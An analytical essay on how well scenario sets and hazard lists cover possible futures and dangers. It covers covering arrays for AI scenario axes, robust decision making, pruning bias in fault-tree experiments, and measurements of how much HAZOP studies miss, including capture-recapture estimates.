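The Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, applied morphological analysis to more axes. It began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers, and ruling out one combination of answers to two of the questions removes 128 of them.

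The team wanted causally independent factors, so it dropped job loss, which it thought depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. A year later, the Government Office for Science gave job loss its own axis. Leaving job loss out avoids counting the same cause twice, but it also makes it harder to describe a future in which AI is very autonomous and most people keep their jobs.

The Centre ruled out some combinations because they seemed unrealistic, such as an AI arms race between the United States and China without AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The team reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a security priority without that speed-up. This reasoning is weak because governments can race to build AI that they expect but do not yet have.

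The team also left out the possibility that anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. The Centre explains this in its account of the method, but someone who reads only the five scenarios published in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) could mistake the link between open models and misuse for a finding.

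### How many pairs can five scenarios show?

Five scenarios can't cover all 32 combinations of extremes on five axes, but they might cover all four combinations for every pair of axes. A policy that fails when AI is both very capable and freely available would then face those conditions in at least one scenario.

Software testers also have to choose a few cases from many. A program with 20 on-off settings has over a million configurations, so testers look for a small set, called a covering array, that includes all four on-off combinations of every pair of settings. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that most software errors come from interactions among a small number of settings, which makes testing pairs worthwhile. Nobody has shown that most policy failures also come from interactions among a few factors.

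The survey *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer with working out how many tests are needed, in papers published in 1973. By their result, N scenarios can show every pair of extremes for at most C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) axes, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Scenarios | Most axes for which they can show every pair |
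|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 8 | 35 |

Five scenarios can cover at most four axes if each extreme of an axis must appear with both extremes of every other axis. Each extreme then needs at least two scenarios, so each axis splits the five into a pair and a group of three. For any two axes, some scenario must belong to both pairs. The two pairs can't be identical, or the axes would always vary together. Each axis therefore needs a different pair, and every two pairs must share a scenario. At most four pairs can meet these conditions, which happens when one scenario is paired with each of the others.

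Five scenarios are therefore enough for the four axes that CEPS used. This set shows all 24 pairs:

| Scenario | Governance | Research driven by | AI progress | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coordinated | Markets | Exponential | Automates |
| B | Coordinated | Governments | Logarithmic | Augments |
| C | Fragmented | Markets | Logarithmic | Augments |
| D | Fragmented | Governments | Exponential | Augments |
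| E | Fragmented | Governments | Logarithmic | Automates |

Scenarios B to E each share exactly one value with A. Choi, Kim and Oh (2011) note that Katona also proved that an array of the largest possible size has essentially only one form. Every other five-scenario solution for four axes therefore follows the same pattern from a different starting scenario. There are only 16 such solutions, so a team that finds scenario D incoherent can't replace it alone and still cover every pair.

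Five scenarios cannot show every pair of extremes from different axes, either for the UK's five axes of 2023 or for its six of 2026, but six can. To show every combination of three extremes, Lawrence and colleagues list a minimum of ten scenarios for five axes and 12 for six.

### What the UK sets cover

The theorem explains only a small part of what the UK sets leave out. Five axes have 40 pairs of extremes, and five scenarios can include at most 38 of them. The 2023 set includes 24, if scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high. Half of the 16 missing pairs involve high global cooperation, because no scenario scored above 3 on that axis. Even if every 3 counts as both high and low, six pairs are still missing, including unsafe AI that a few companies control.

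By the stricter count, the 2026 set includes 34 of 60 pairs, while the best possible set of five scenarios would include 57. The 2026 set has a scenario with a tightly controlled and unsafe system, but none with very capable AI and low adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although the opposite is possible.

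These counts make the sets look worse than they are. Some missing pairs may be impossible, and a good team should leave those out. The scores also leave out much of what the narratives contain. In 2023, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" had the second-largest difference in scores of any two scenarios, but the Office merged them in 2026 because they overlapped. Both were about advanced AI that people struggle to control, and no axis measured that directly enough to show the similarity.

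### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Researchers at RAND developed a method for choosing scenarios after the analysis. Lempert (2020), who works on the method at RAND, lists faults in scenarios that experts choose, including bias, a weak connection to the decision, and failure to find the best small set. He argues that scenarios should "emerge from analysis, not be assembled as inputs to it".

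RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method, robust decision making, as a cycle of four steps. First, analysts and decision makers agree on the goals, the possible plans and the uncertainties. A computer model then calculates how a plan performs in thousands or even millions of futures. In the third step, scenario discovery, statistical software searches for what the plan's failures have in common. Finally, the decision makers compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, and may go back and change a plan.

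*A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applies this approach to water management in California. Suppose a water agency tests its plan in 10,000 simulated futures and the plan fails in 1,200. The software finds that the plan fails in 900 of the 1,000 futures where rainfall drops by more than 8% and demand grows by more than 15%. The agency can call this combination "Dry and Crowded" and write a story about it.

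The agency also knows that this scenario accounts for 900 of the 1,200 failures, or 75%, and it can search the other 300 for a second rule. A vote among experts gives no such figure. But the 75% covers only simulated failures, so it doesn't account for causes that the model leaves out. If the model has no earthquakes, more runs won't reveal that the plan depends on an aqueduct that crosses a fault. Similarly, American war planners' blast calculations left out fire, so repeating them would never have predicted fire damage.

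The method also needs a model that can calculate whether a plan has failed. Engineers have usable models of rivers and reservoirs, but to test an AI treaty this way, someone would first have to write equations for how rival governments and companies respond to it. The results would depend heavily on the guesses in those equations.

### Choosing scenarios that differ

Other researchers choose a small set by how much its scenarios differ from each other. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg) applied a mathematical measure of diversity to the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that a more diverse set was possible. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) later examined six widely used sets and judged their diversity relatively good. It also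 noted that adding scenarios to cover more possibilities can make a set more repetitive.

A diverse set of scenarios may not help a water agency choose between plans, because every plan may work equally well in each of them. But if the agency looks only for futures in which its plans fail, it may end up with five versions of the same drought. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore used both criteria in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*. They simulated a large number of futures for water infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, then had a computer search for a small, diverse set that exposed weaknesses in the plans. They introduced the criteria one at a time so they could see how each changed the selection.

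A team without a simulation could still use part of this method. With 13 candidate scenarios, a computer could compare all 1,287 possible sets of five, and experts could then choose from the ten most diverse sets. The experts would still judge which futures are interesting, but they would be comparing whole sets.

### What readers can absorb, and what nobody proposed

The usual argument for a short list is that people can't use a long one. Shell's team settled on two scenarios after watching how managers handled three. The Centre for Future Generations aimed for no more than about ten, a sensible guess at how many its readers could take in, and then published five with alternative endings. Several of the five share their early years and split at a particular event, so readers have less to learn than they would from entirely separate stories.

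For a team with five or six axes, a sixth scenario looks worth the extra reading, because the set can then cover every pair. Adding more scenarios brings much less, since six are enough for up to ten axes. Covering every triple would take ten or 12 scenarios, and few ministers would read them all. A team could keep the larger set for its analysts and give ministers the six.

All of these methods work only with axes or model inputs that somebody has proposed. CEPS's table of four axes would show all 24 pairs even if the most important factor were a fifth one that nobody had mentioned. The timing of outside consultation therefore matters. The UK's experts attended workshops that helped draw up the list of uncertainties. The Centre for Future Generations had settled on its nine questions before it sent its main group of outside experts a draft of the scenarios and asked them about gaps. Their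 comments led the Centre to add a second ending to its arms-race scenario, in which the rivalry lasts for years without open war.

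## Do people notice what a list of causes leaves out?

When the Centre for Future Generations asked outside experts about gaps in its draft scenarios, it assumed that people who look at a list can tell what is missing. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested an easier version of this task, in which people judge how much "everything else" matters without having to name the missing items. Even people who know the subject well usually underestimate it.

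### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one to show why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six branches for named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

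*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which college students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car would not start, and said how many of the delays each branch of a tree of causes accounted for. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw a "pruned" tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions to both groups included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

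| Share of delays | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
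| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined. Removing those branches does not make the faults any rarer, so "all other problems" should have risen by 39 points, from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose by six points. In what psychologists call pruning bias, students who saw the shortened tree attributed the other 33 points to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, which were still listed.

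A second study found the same thing. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree estimated a lower overall chance of a car failing to start than people who saw the full tree.

The 46.8% comes from other students' answers, which the experimenters did not check against garage records. The experiment therefore shows that the list changed people's answers, but not what the right answer was. Somebody also chose the causes in the full tree, so it may omit some too. If people give too little to "all other problems" when three branches are missing, they may well do the same when the tree looks complete, in which case even 7.8% is too low.

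### Mechanics, doctors and managers

Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the test with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen of them saw the full tree and gave 6% to "all other problems". Another 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave 21.5% to "all other problems", but the first group's answers implied that it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

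Expertise may help people notice what is missing. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance, but a later study points the same way. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

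Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found the bias among professional managers, and doctors have it too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest did the same for a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

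Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while doctors with the long list gave the same set of possibilities 69%. Pain in that part of the abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so the doctors with the short list had good reason to notice the gap, and to a large extent they did. But they still put gastroenteritis at 31%, about twice the 16% given by the doctors with the long list.

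### Why the missing share goes to the wrong place

The bias has several possible causes, and they call for different remedies. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. One is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver thinks of worn spark plugs on reading "ignition system" but of nothing in particular on reading "all other problems".

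Another explanation is ambiguity. If the ignition branch is missing, a driver who thinks of spark plugs may reasonably file them under "engine". The share for spark plugs then goes to a named branch, even though the driver hasn't forgotten them.

The third is credibility, since readers may assume that the tree includes the important causes and that anything left off must be minor. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately watched people think of causes and sort them into categories. They found that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity adds to the problem when the categories are unclear. They could trace none of the underestimate to credibility.

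If people underrate what they can't call to mind, making them think of more causes should help. Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported that it did, but only partly. But the *Ease of Recall* study found that people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave less weight to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with fewer. Finding many reasons felt hard, and they seem to have taken this as a sign that few other problems existed.

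In further experiments in the same study, people who knew little about the subject relied on how hard the task felt, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking a security engineer for ten more ways that an AI agent could leak data is therefore probably worthwhile. A newly appointed official who gets stuck after four may conclude that the list is nearly complete.

### Dividing one cause into two

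People's estimates also depend on how finely a list divides the causes it does include. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important to people when it was split into two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative Ā is:

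P(A, Ā) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(Ā))

Suppose a doctor gives gastroenteritis a support of 3 and "something else" a support of 7. The doctor then puts the probability of gastroenteritis at 3/10, or 30%. If naming appendicitis and two other diseases raises the support for "something else" to 16, that probability falls to 3/19, or about 16%, even though nothing about the patient has changed. These invented numbers give roughly the drop that Redelmeier and colleagues observed.

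The length of a list can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a CAT scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. 20% said yes when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32% did when it also named four other conditions, including bleeding around the brain. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

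### When a scenario makes its own outcome seem likelier

Describing a possibility can also make people overestimate its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues told 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The doctors surely knew that a patient might live for five years, but they gave extra weight to whichever outcome they were asked about.

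Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, found a larger effect among people who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters. The 32 planners saw a map of a marked search area where a deer hunter had gone missing. Half of them first estimated the chance that the hunter had left the area, averaging 19%, and then estimated the chance of each of five specific ways he could have left. Those five estimates added up to 72%. When Hill asked again for the overall chance that the hunter had left, the average answer was 22%.

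Both 19% and 22% may be too low, and an estimate that is too low can prolong a search. Hill writes that when searches take too long, it is most often because the lost person has left the area and the planners extend the search too late. Planners use Bayes' theorem to raise the probability that the person is outside the area each time a search fails, but the result depends heavily on their initial estimate. Suppose each full search of the area has a 70% chance of finding someone who is there. If the planners start with a 20% chance that the hunter is outside, two failed searches raise it to 74%. If they start with 5%, two failed searches raise it to only 37%, and they may well search the same woods a third time. The US Coast Guard calls a similar problem in searches for missing boats "scenario lock".

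Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes scenario exercises in which political experts imagined different futures for countries such as Canada. As they considered more specific futures, they raised their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes until the totals passed 100%. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts whom Tetlock calls foxes. LeCompte notes in a review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. Their willingness to consider many possibilities seems to have led them to take too many seriously.

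Each step added to a story makes it less probable, but often more convincing. If three independent steps have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, the chance that all three happen is 6%. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people about combinations of three independent events. Fewer than half consistently rated a combination as no more likely than its least likely event, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the combined probability.

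### Two errors that need different corrections

Pruning bias is easy to confuse with the effect of imagining a scenario, because the shares in a fault tree must add up to 100, so the named branches gain whatever "all other problems" loses. But pruning bias concerns causes left out of the tree, whereas the doctors in Tel Aviv overestimated how likely outcomes were even though nothing had been left out.

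Correcting one error may not fix the other, and may make it worse. Someone who notices that the four survival estimates add up to 164% can scale them down to 100%. This would not have helped the students with the pruned tree, because their answers already added up to 100%. They needed more branches, but naming more also gives people more possibilities to overrate, as the planners did when they considered five ways out of the woods.

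Scenario training can still improve judgement when it deals with both errors. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) say that the first step in the course is to make the probabilities add up correctly.

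Over the following months, forecasters with scenario training were modestly more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were slightly more accurate still. Mellers and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). Among people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The organisers combined the two courses the next year.

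The tournament can't show whether scenario training helps people find missing possibilities. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before a certain date, so they already had a complete list of outcomes. A 2001 smallpox exercise, "Dark Winter", is better evidence that a scenario can reveal gaps. According to *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), it showed policymakers that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict. Those lessons were useful however likely a smallpox attack was.

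### What carries over to AI risk lists

None of these experiments involved AI, and we shouldn't apply their numbers to it. The students' figure was about a third of what it should have been, but that is no reason to triple a company's estimate for "other risks". Cars fail to start every day, so anyone who doubts a fault tree can check it against garages' records of the causes, but no such records exist for an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic.

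The experiments also measured how well people recall known causes. The experimenters had to know what they were removing from the list, and most drivers have heard of an ignition system. An experiment like this can't measure how people allow for a danger that nobody has thought of. They probably do no better with such dangers than with known causes left off a list, but this is a guess.

The way a list divides its entries probably affects readers of AI risk lists too, since the effect appeared with cars and with patients, and among experts as well as students. Suppose a company lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud separately, but puts every accident caused by an AI agent under one heading. Its managers will probably give misuse a larger share of the testing budget than if the list had one entry for misuse and three for accidents. Credibility may also matter more than it did in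 Russo and Kolzow's study. A driver can check a fault tree against memories of cars that broke down, whereas a member of the public has little basis for judging a laboratory's risk list except trust in whoever wrote it.

Montgomery and Nelson worry more about the opposite error in AI, where they argue that exotic scenarios crowd out commonplace ones. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's observation that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. They advise changing as little as possible about the present when imagining the future, and not assuming machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. This would make scenarios less fanciful, but a planner who followed it strictly in 2020 would have left out much of what AI systems can do now.

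Companies could test their own reviewers cheaply by repeating the fault-tree experiment. They would show half the reviewers the full list of risks and the other half the same list with three entries removed, then compare the weight each group gives to "everything else". The result would show how far to trust the reviewers when they say little is missing, though not how complete the list is.

Hill suggests that search planners consider how the lost person might have left the area before they divide it up, or that half the team start from the outside and half from the inside. An AI safety team could also have half its members look for harms beyond the listed threats before they read the list. Hill warns that starting outside the area could make search planners give up on the original area too early, since searchers often walk past a lost person once or twice before finding them.

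## How much does a HAZOP study miss, and how has that been measured?

The mechanics and doctors who judged shortened lists had to rely on memory to notice what was missing. Chemical engineers use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a procedure that prompts them for dangers one at a time. Since the 1980s they have also tried to measure how much it misses. Their figures imply that a HAZOP finds between about 30% and 95% of what it should. The range is wide largely because they measured different things.

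### One row of a HAZOP worksheet

HAZOP goes back to 1964, when a division of the British chemical company ICI examined the design of a new phenol plant. ICI was building larger plants quickly in the 1960s, and some did badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of startup. ICI's engineers wanted to find such problems while plants were still being designed. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) describes HAZOP as almost universally accepted for process plants.

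A HAZOP team usually includes people who designed the plant, people who know how to run it, and an independent leader. They work from a drawing of the pipes, vessels and instruments, which they divide into nodes, such as one vessel or one length of pipe. For each node they state the design intent, meaning what is supposed to happen there. They then combine parameters, such as flow or temperature, with guide words, such as "more" or "reverse", to identify possible deviations from that intent. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and which safeguards exist, and recommends a change if the safeguards are not enough.

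Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a real plant through this process. The Danish company Grindsted Products was building a unit to separate methanol from another product, urethane. A storage tank fed the mixture to a steam-heated kettle, where the methanol boiled off. One row of the worksheet for the feed line could look like this:

| Step | Entry |
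|---|---|
| Node | The feed line from the storage tank to the kettle |
| Design intent | Liquid flows to the kettle when its level drops below a set point |
| Parameter | Flow |
| Guide word | Reverse |
| Deviation | Flow from the kettle back to the tank |
| Cause | Pressure in the kettle rises above the pressure in the line |
| Consequence | Hot methanol vapour reaches the tank, escapes through its vent and may catch fire |
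| Safeguard | Nothing in the line blocks vapour |
| Recommendation | Add a U-shaped bend that holds liquid, and a valve |

The cause is a plausible example, but the danger and the two remedies come from the study. Changes at this stage are easy. For example, Grindsted's team moved one fitting to a safer position in less than a minute with an eraser and a pencil.

### Why it covers deviations better than causes

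The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "as well as" and "other than". The consultancy Primatech explains that "part of" means only some of the intention is achieved, "as well as" means something else happens too, and "other than" means something quite different happens instead. With seven guide words and five parameters, a team has 35 prompts for each node. Some of these make no sense, but the team can go through them all and know when it has finished.

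HAZOP has a better claim to completeness than a brainstorm because a limited number of physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure, level and concentration, describe the state of a vessel. If something goes wrong inside the vessel, at least one of these quantities will normally depart from its intended value. Taylor and colleagues therefore thought the method should in principle give a complete analysis of disturbances.

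The team has no such grid for causes. Reverse flow might come from a blocked outlet, a stopped pump, a valve left open or a hose on the wrong coupling, and someone in the room has to think of each one. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies for *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They credit HAZOP with a high level of completeness for deviations, but warn that a team can still fail to recognise a cause or consequence of a deviation it is discussing. They also find some guide words hard to use well because they are catch-alls. "Other than", like Kaplan and Garrick's residual category, doesn't specify what it covers.

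In his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, the Finnish researcher Suokas traced many of HAZOP's omissions to this part of the procedure. He found that the search is more like a rule of thumb that usually helps than an algorithm that is certain to reach every answer.

Giving a HAZOP team more prompts can help it find more disturbances. Grindsted's team first analysed a reactor, using sheets that listed only the disturbances, and then a distillation unit, using sheets that also listed common causes and cures. On the equipment that the two designs shared, the team recorded nine potential disturbances with the first sheets and 19 with the second, and the resulting changes to the plant rose from two to 12. The new sheets may not account for the whole increase, because the team had already studied similar equipment once. Taylor and colleagues thought the new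 sheets helped most towards the end of a long session, when imagination and patience ran low.

In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant suggests a modest version of completeness: the team states a criterion, shows that it has found every hazard the criterion covers, and then asks which phenomena lie outside it. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, likewise wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had not investigated. A HAZOP team can meet such a criterion for deviations in pressure or flow, but this gives little indication of how many causes it has overlooked.

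### Looking back from accidents

One way to look for omissions is to start with accidents and check whether anyone had listed them. The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious accidents at chemical plants. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009), a member of its staff, reviewed what its cases had shown about earlier hazard reviews. *Results Matter*, by the Canadian engineer MacGregor, summarises the figures, which cover 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008 that killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common contributing fault was that the hazard review had failed to identify credible causes.

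These figures show that hazards missed by a HAZOP can lead to deaths, but not how often HAZOPs miss hazards. Suppose a plant has 100 hazards, its HAZOP team finds 90, and engineers deal with all 90 perfectly. Every later accident will come from the ten that the team missed. Someone who studied only the accidents would conclude that the review had failed every time, even though it found 90% of the hazards.

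Accidents are more useful for showing how a review goes wrong. *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP* (Wu and Lind, 2017) reproduces a list of 17 ways this can happen, with examples from US Chemical Safety Board cases for 12 of them. At T2 Laboratories, nobody properly understood the hazards of the chemical reaction. In a case involving oleum, a form of concentrated sulphuric acid, the drawing did not show an emergency power supply. The review at BP's Texas City refinery left out start-up and shutdown, and relied on alarms that did not work.

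The five entries without an example include hazards outside the scope of the review and limits inherent in the method. Examples may be missing partly because it is much easier for investigators to show that a team ignored an earlier incident at the same plant than to show that no team using the method would have done better.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, scored HAZOP and three other methods against descriptions of 51 disturbances and accidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether HAZOP or any of the other methods would have identified it in an analysis of the whole plant.

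The overall score was 55%, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The scores cover all four methods, so they don't show how well HAZOP did on its own. They may also be too high because the evaluators already knew what had happened, and an analyst who reads that a worker opened the wrong valve can easily believe that a good team would have thought of it.

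### Following one plant from drawing to start-up

Taylor and colleagues avoided some of this hindsight by analysing the Grindsted unit before it ran, then recording the hazards that turned up later. They scored each analysis by the share of hazards it found, but noted that one could also use the share of expected loss.

After the HAZOP, the team did an action error analysis. For each step of the operating procedure, the analysts ask what would happen if the operator acted too early or too late, did too much or too little, used the wrong object, or did nothing. The team then went through a checklist drawn from about 2,000 accident reports, and a safety officer inspected the plant before it started up.

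They counted about 200 significant hazards that someone could have spotted on the drawings. HAZOP found 35% of them, and adding the action error analysis raised the share to 99%. About 20 more hazards were not visible on any drawing and were found only at the plant. Including those lowers HAZOP's share to about 32%. The design changes split similarly, with 12 from the HAZOP and 23 from the action error analysis.

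The 35% figure is unfair to HAZOP. The team held its HAZOP meetings before anyone had written the operating procedures, so it could hardly examine mistakes in following them. The unit also worked in batches, so a valve position that was normal at one stage could be dangerous at the next. Finally, the HAZOP took 15 person-hours of meetings, compared with 45 for the action error analysis.

The total number of hazards is uncertain too. Taylor and colleagues had to assume that they had found every hazard by the time the plant started, and called their account a half-term report that only years of operation could confirm. But Rushton and colleagues point out that even about 15 years of satisfactory running would not show that a plant has no serious design fault, since such faults may cause trouble very rarely.

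One late discovery shows how hard it can be to score a list of hazards. Just before start-up, the engineers realised that a single controller fault could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noted this general problem months earlier, but had worded the action sheet ambiguously and then solved only part of the problem. An auditor checking the worksheets would count the hazard as found, although the plant nearly started up with it still present.

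### Two methods on the same plant

MacGregor compared HAZOP with another method, Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM), at three oil and gas facilities. In PFFM, an analyst follows the flow through the drawings before the meeting and lists the component failures and operator mistakes that could occur. The team then works out what each would lead to. HAZOP instead starts with a deviation and works back to its causes.

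| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil upgrade | 62 | 93 |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 |
| Coking unit | 688 | 1,470 |
| Total | 822 | 1,682 |

HAZOP listed about half as many causes as PFFM. MacGregor regards this as proof that PFFM is better, but he has promoted the method in print since 2004. At the first two sites, he also compared a team's HAZOP with worksheets that an analyst had filled in at a desk and no second team had met to discuss.

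The counts partly reflect the format of PFFM, which applies six standard questions to every stream that enters the facility, so the list grows quickly whether or not the answers matter. MacGregor does not say how many of the extra causes could lead to a serious accident. He estimates that one HAZOP leader's reviews could leave more than 32 potentially serious causes undetected in a year, but this is based on his guesses that 10% of missed causes could release something hazardous and that 10% of those lack adequate safeguards. If each share were 3%, the estimate would be about three.

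The HAZOP teams also found things that were missing from the desk worksheets. At the heavy oil site, identifying five of the causes required knowledge that only people who worked there had, such as where equipment stood and how it was maintained. At the gas well, the team thought of forest fires and hailstorms, which PFFM does not normally include.

The coking unit, which heats heavy oil to break it into lighter products, gives the fairest comparison because full teams carried out both reviews. The PFFM team met later and shared only one member, an operator, with the HAZOP team. After MacGregor removed the causes that were essentially the same in both lists, 95 remained that only the HAZOP had found and 1,024 that only PFFM had found. The extra causes had some practical value, since they led the PFFM team to make 111 recommendations, compared with 27 for the causes unique to the HAZOP.

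### Estimating what both lists missed

Two lists also make it possible to estimate how many causes are on neither. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish. If they mark 100 fish, return them to a lake and later catch 80, of which 40 have marks, then the marked fish are probably about half the population. The lake therefore has about 200 fish. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries, and m entries appear on both, the estimated total is:

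N = n₁ × n₂ / m

For the coking unit, the HAZOP list has 688 causes (n₁) and the PFFM list has 1,470 (n₂). The overlap depends on which list is used to calculate it. Subtracting the 95 causes unique to the HAZOP from its 688 leaves 593 matches, while subtracting the 1,024 unique to PFFM from its 1,470 leaves 446.

| | With 593 matches | With 446 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total causes | About 1,700 | About 2,270 |
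| Causes on neither list | About 140 | About 560 |
| Share found by HAZOP | 40% | 30% |
| Share found by PFFM | 86% | 65% |

This calculation is only an illustration, because MacGregor did not make it and his data were not collected for it. But it shows that his comparison probably overstates both methods' coverage. Treating PFFM's list as the full set would put HAZOP's coverage at 688 out of 1,470, or 47%.

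The two match counts should be equal, and they probably differ because of duplicates. MacGregor complains that HAZOP teams often write the same cause under several deviations, whereas PFFM lists each cause once. If the 593 matched HAZOP entries describe only 446 different causes, and the 95 entries unique to HAZOP contain no duplicates, the HAZOP list has about 541 causes. The estimated total then falls to about 1,780, and HAZOP's coverage is 30%. Duplicates therefore make a list look more thorough than it is, and can also inflate the estimated total.

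Shared blind spots instead make the estimated total too low. The formula assumes that a cause on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second, but some causes are much easier to find than others. Suppose a plant has 60 causes that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 that each team has only a 10% chance of finding. Two teams would each find about 58 causes, with about 49 in common. The formula would estimate a total of 69 instead of 100, so each team would appear to have found 84% of the causes when it had found 58%.

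A hazard that neither team could have found does not affect the calculation, so the estimated total may be too low. It could also be too high, because HAZOP and PFFM search in different directions. Each may be good at finding what the other misses, which would make the overlap smaller than chance predicts.

### Several teams on the same plant

Another test is to have different teams study the same plant. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, did this at several sites with pairs of equally expert teams. The paired teams' findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found.

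If the two lists of major scenarios were equally long, capture-recapture would estimate that each team found 95% of all major scenarios and that both missed only about one in 400. These estimates assume that the teams' misses were independent, but both teams used the same method on the same unit. The experiment shows that good HAZOP teams reach similar results, which they would also do if they had the same blind spots.

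European researchers compared teams that did not all use the same method. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, coordinated the first exercise, with 11 teams, from 1988 to 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the final risk results differed enormously and that the organisers could not trace the reasons in enough detail.

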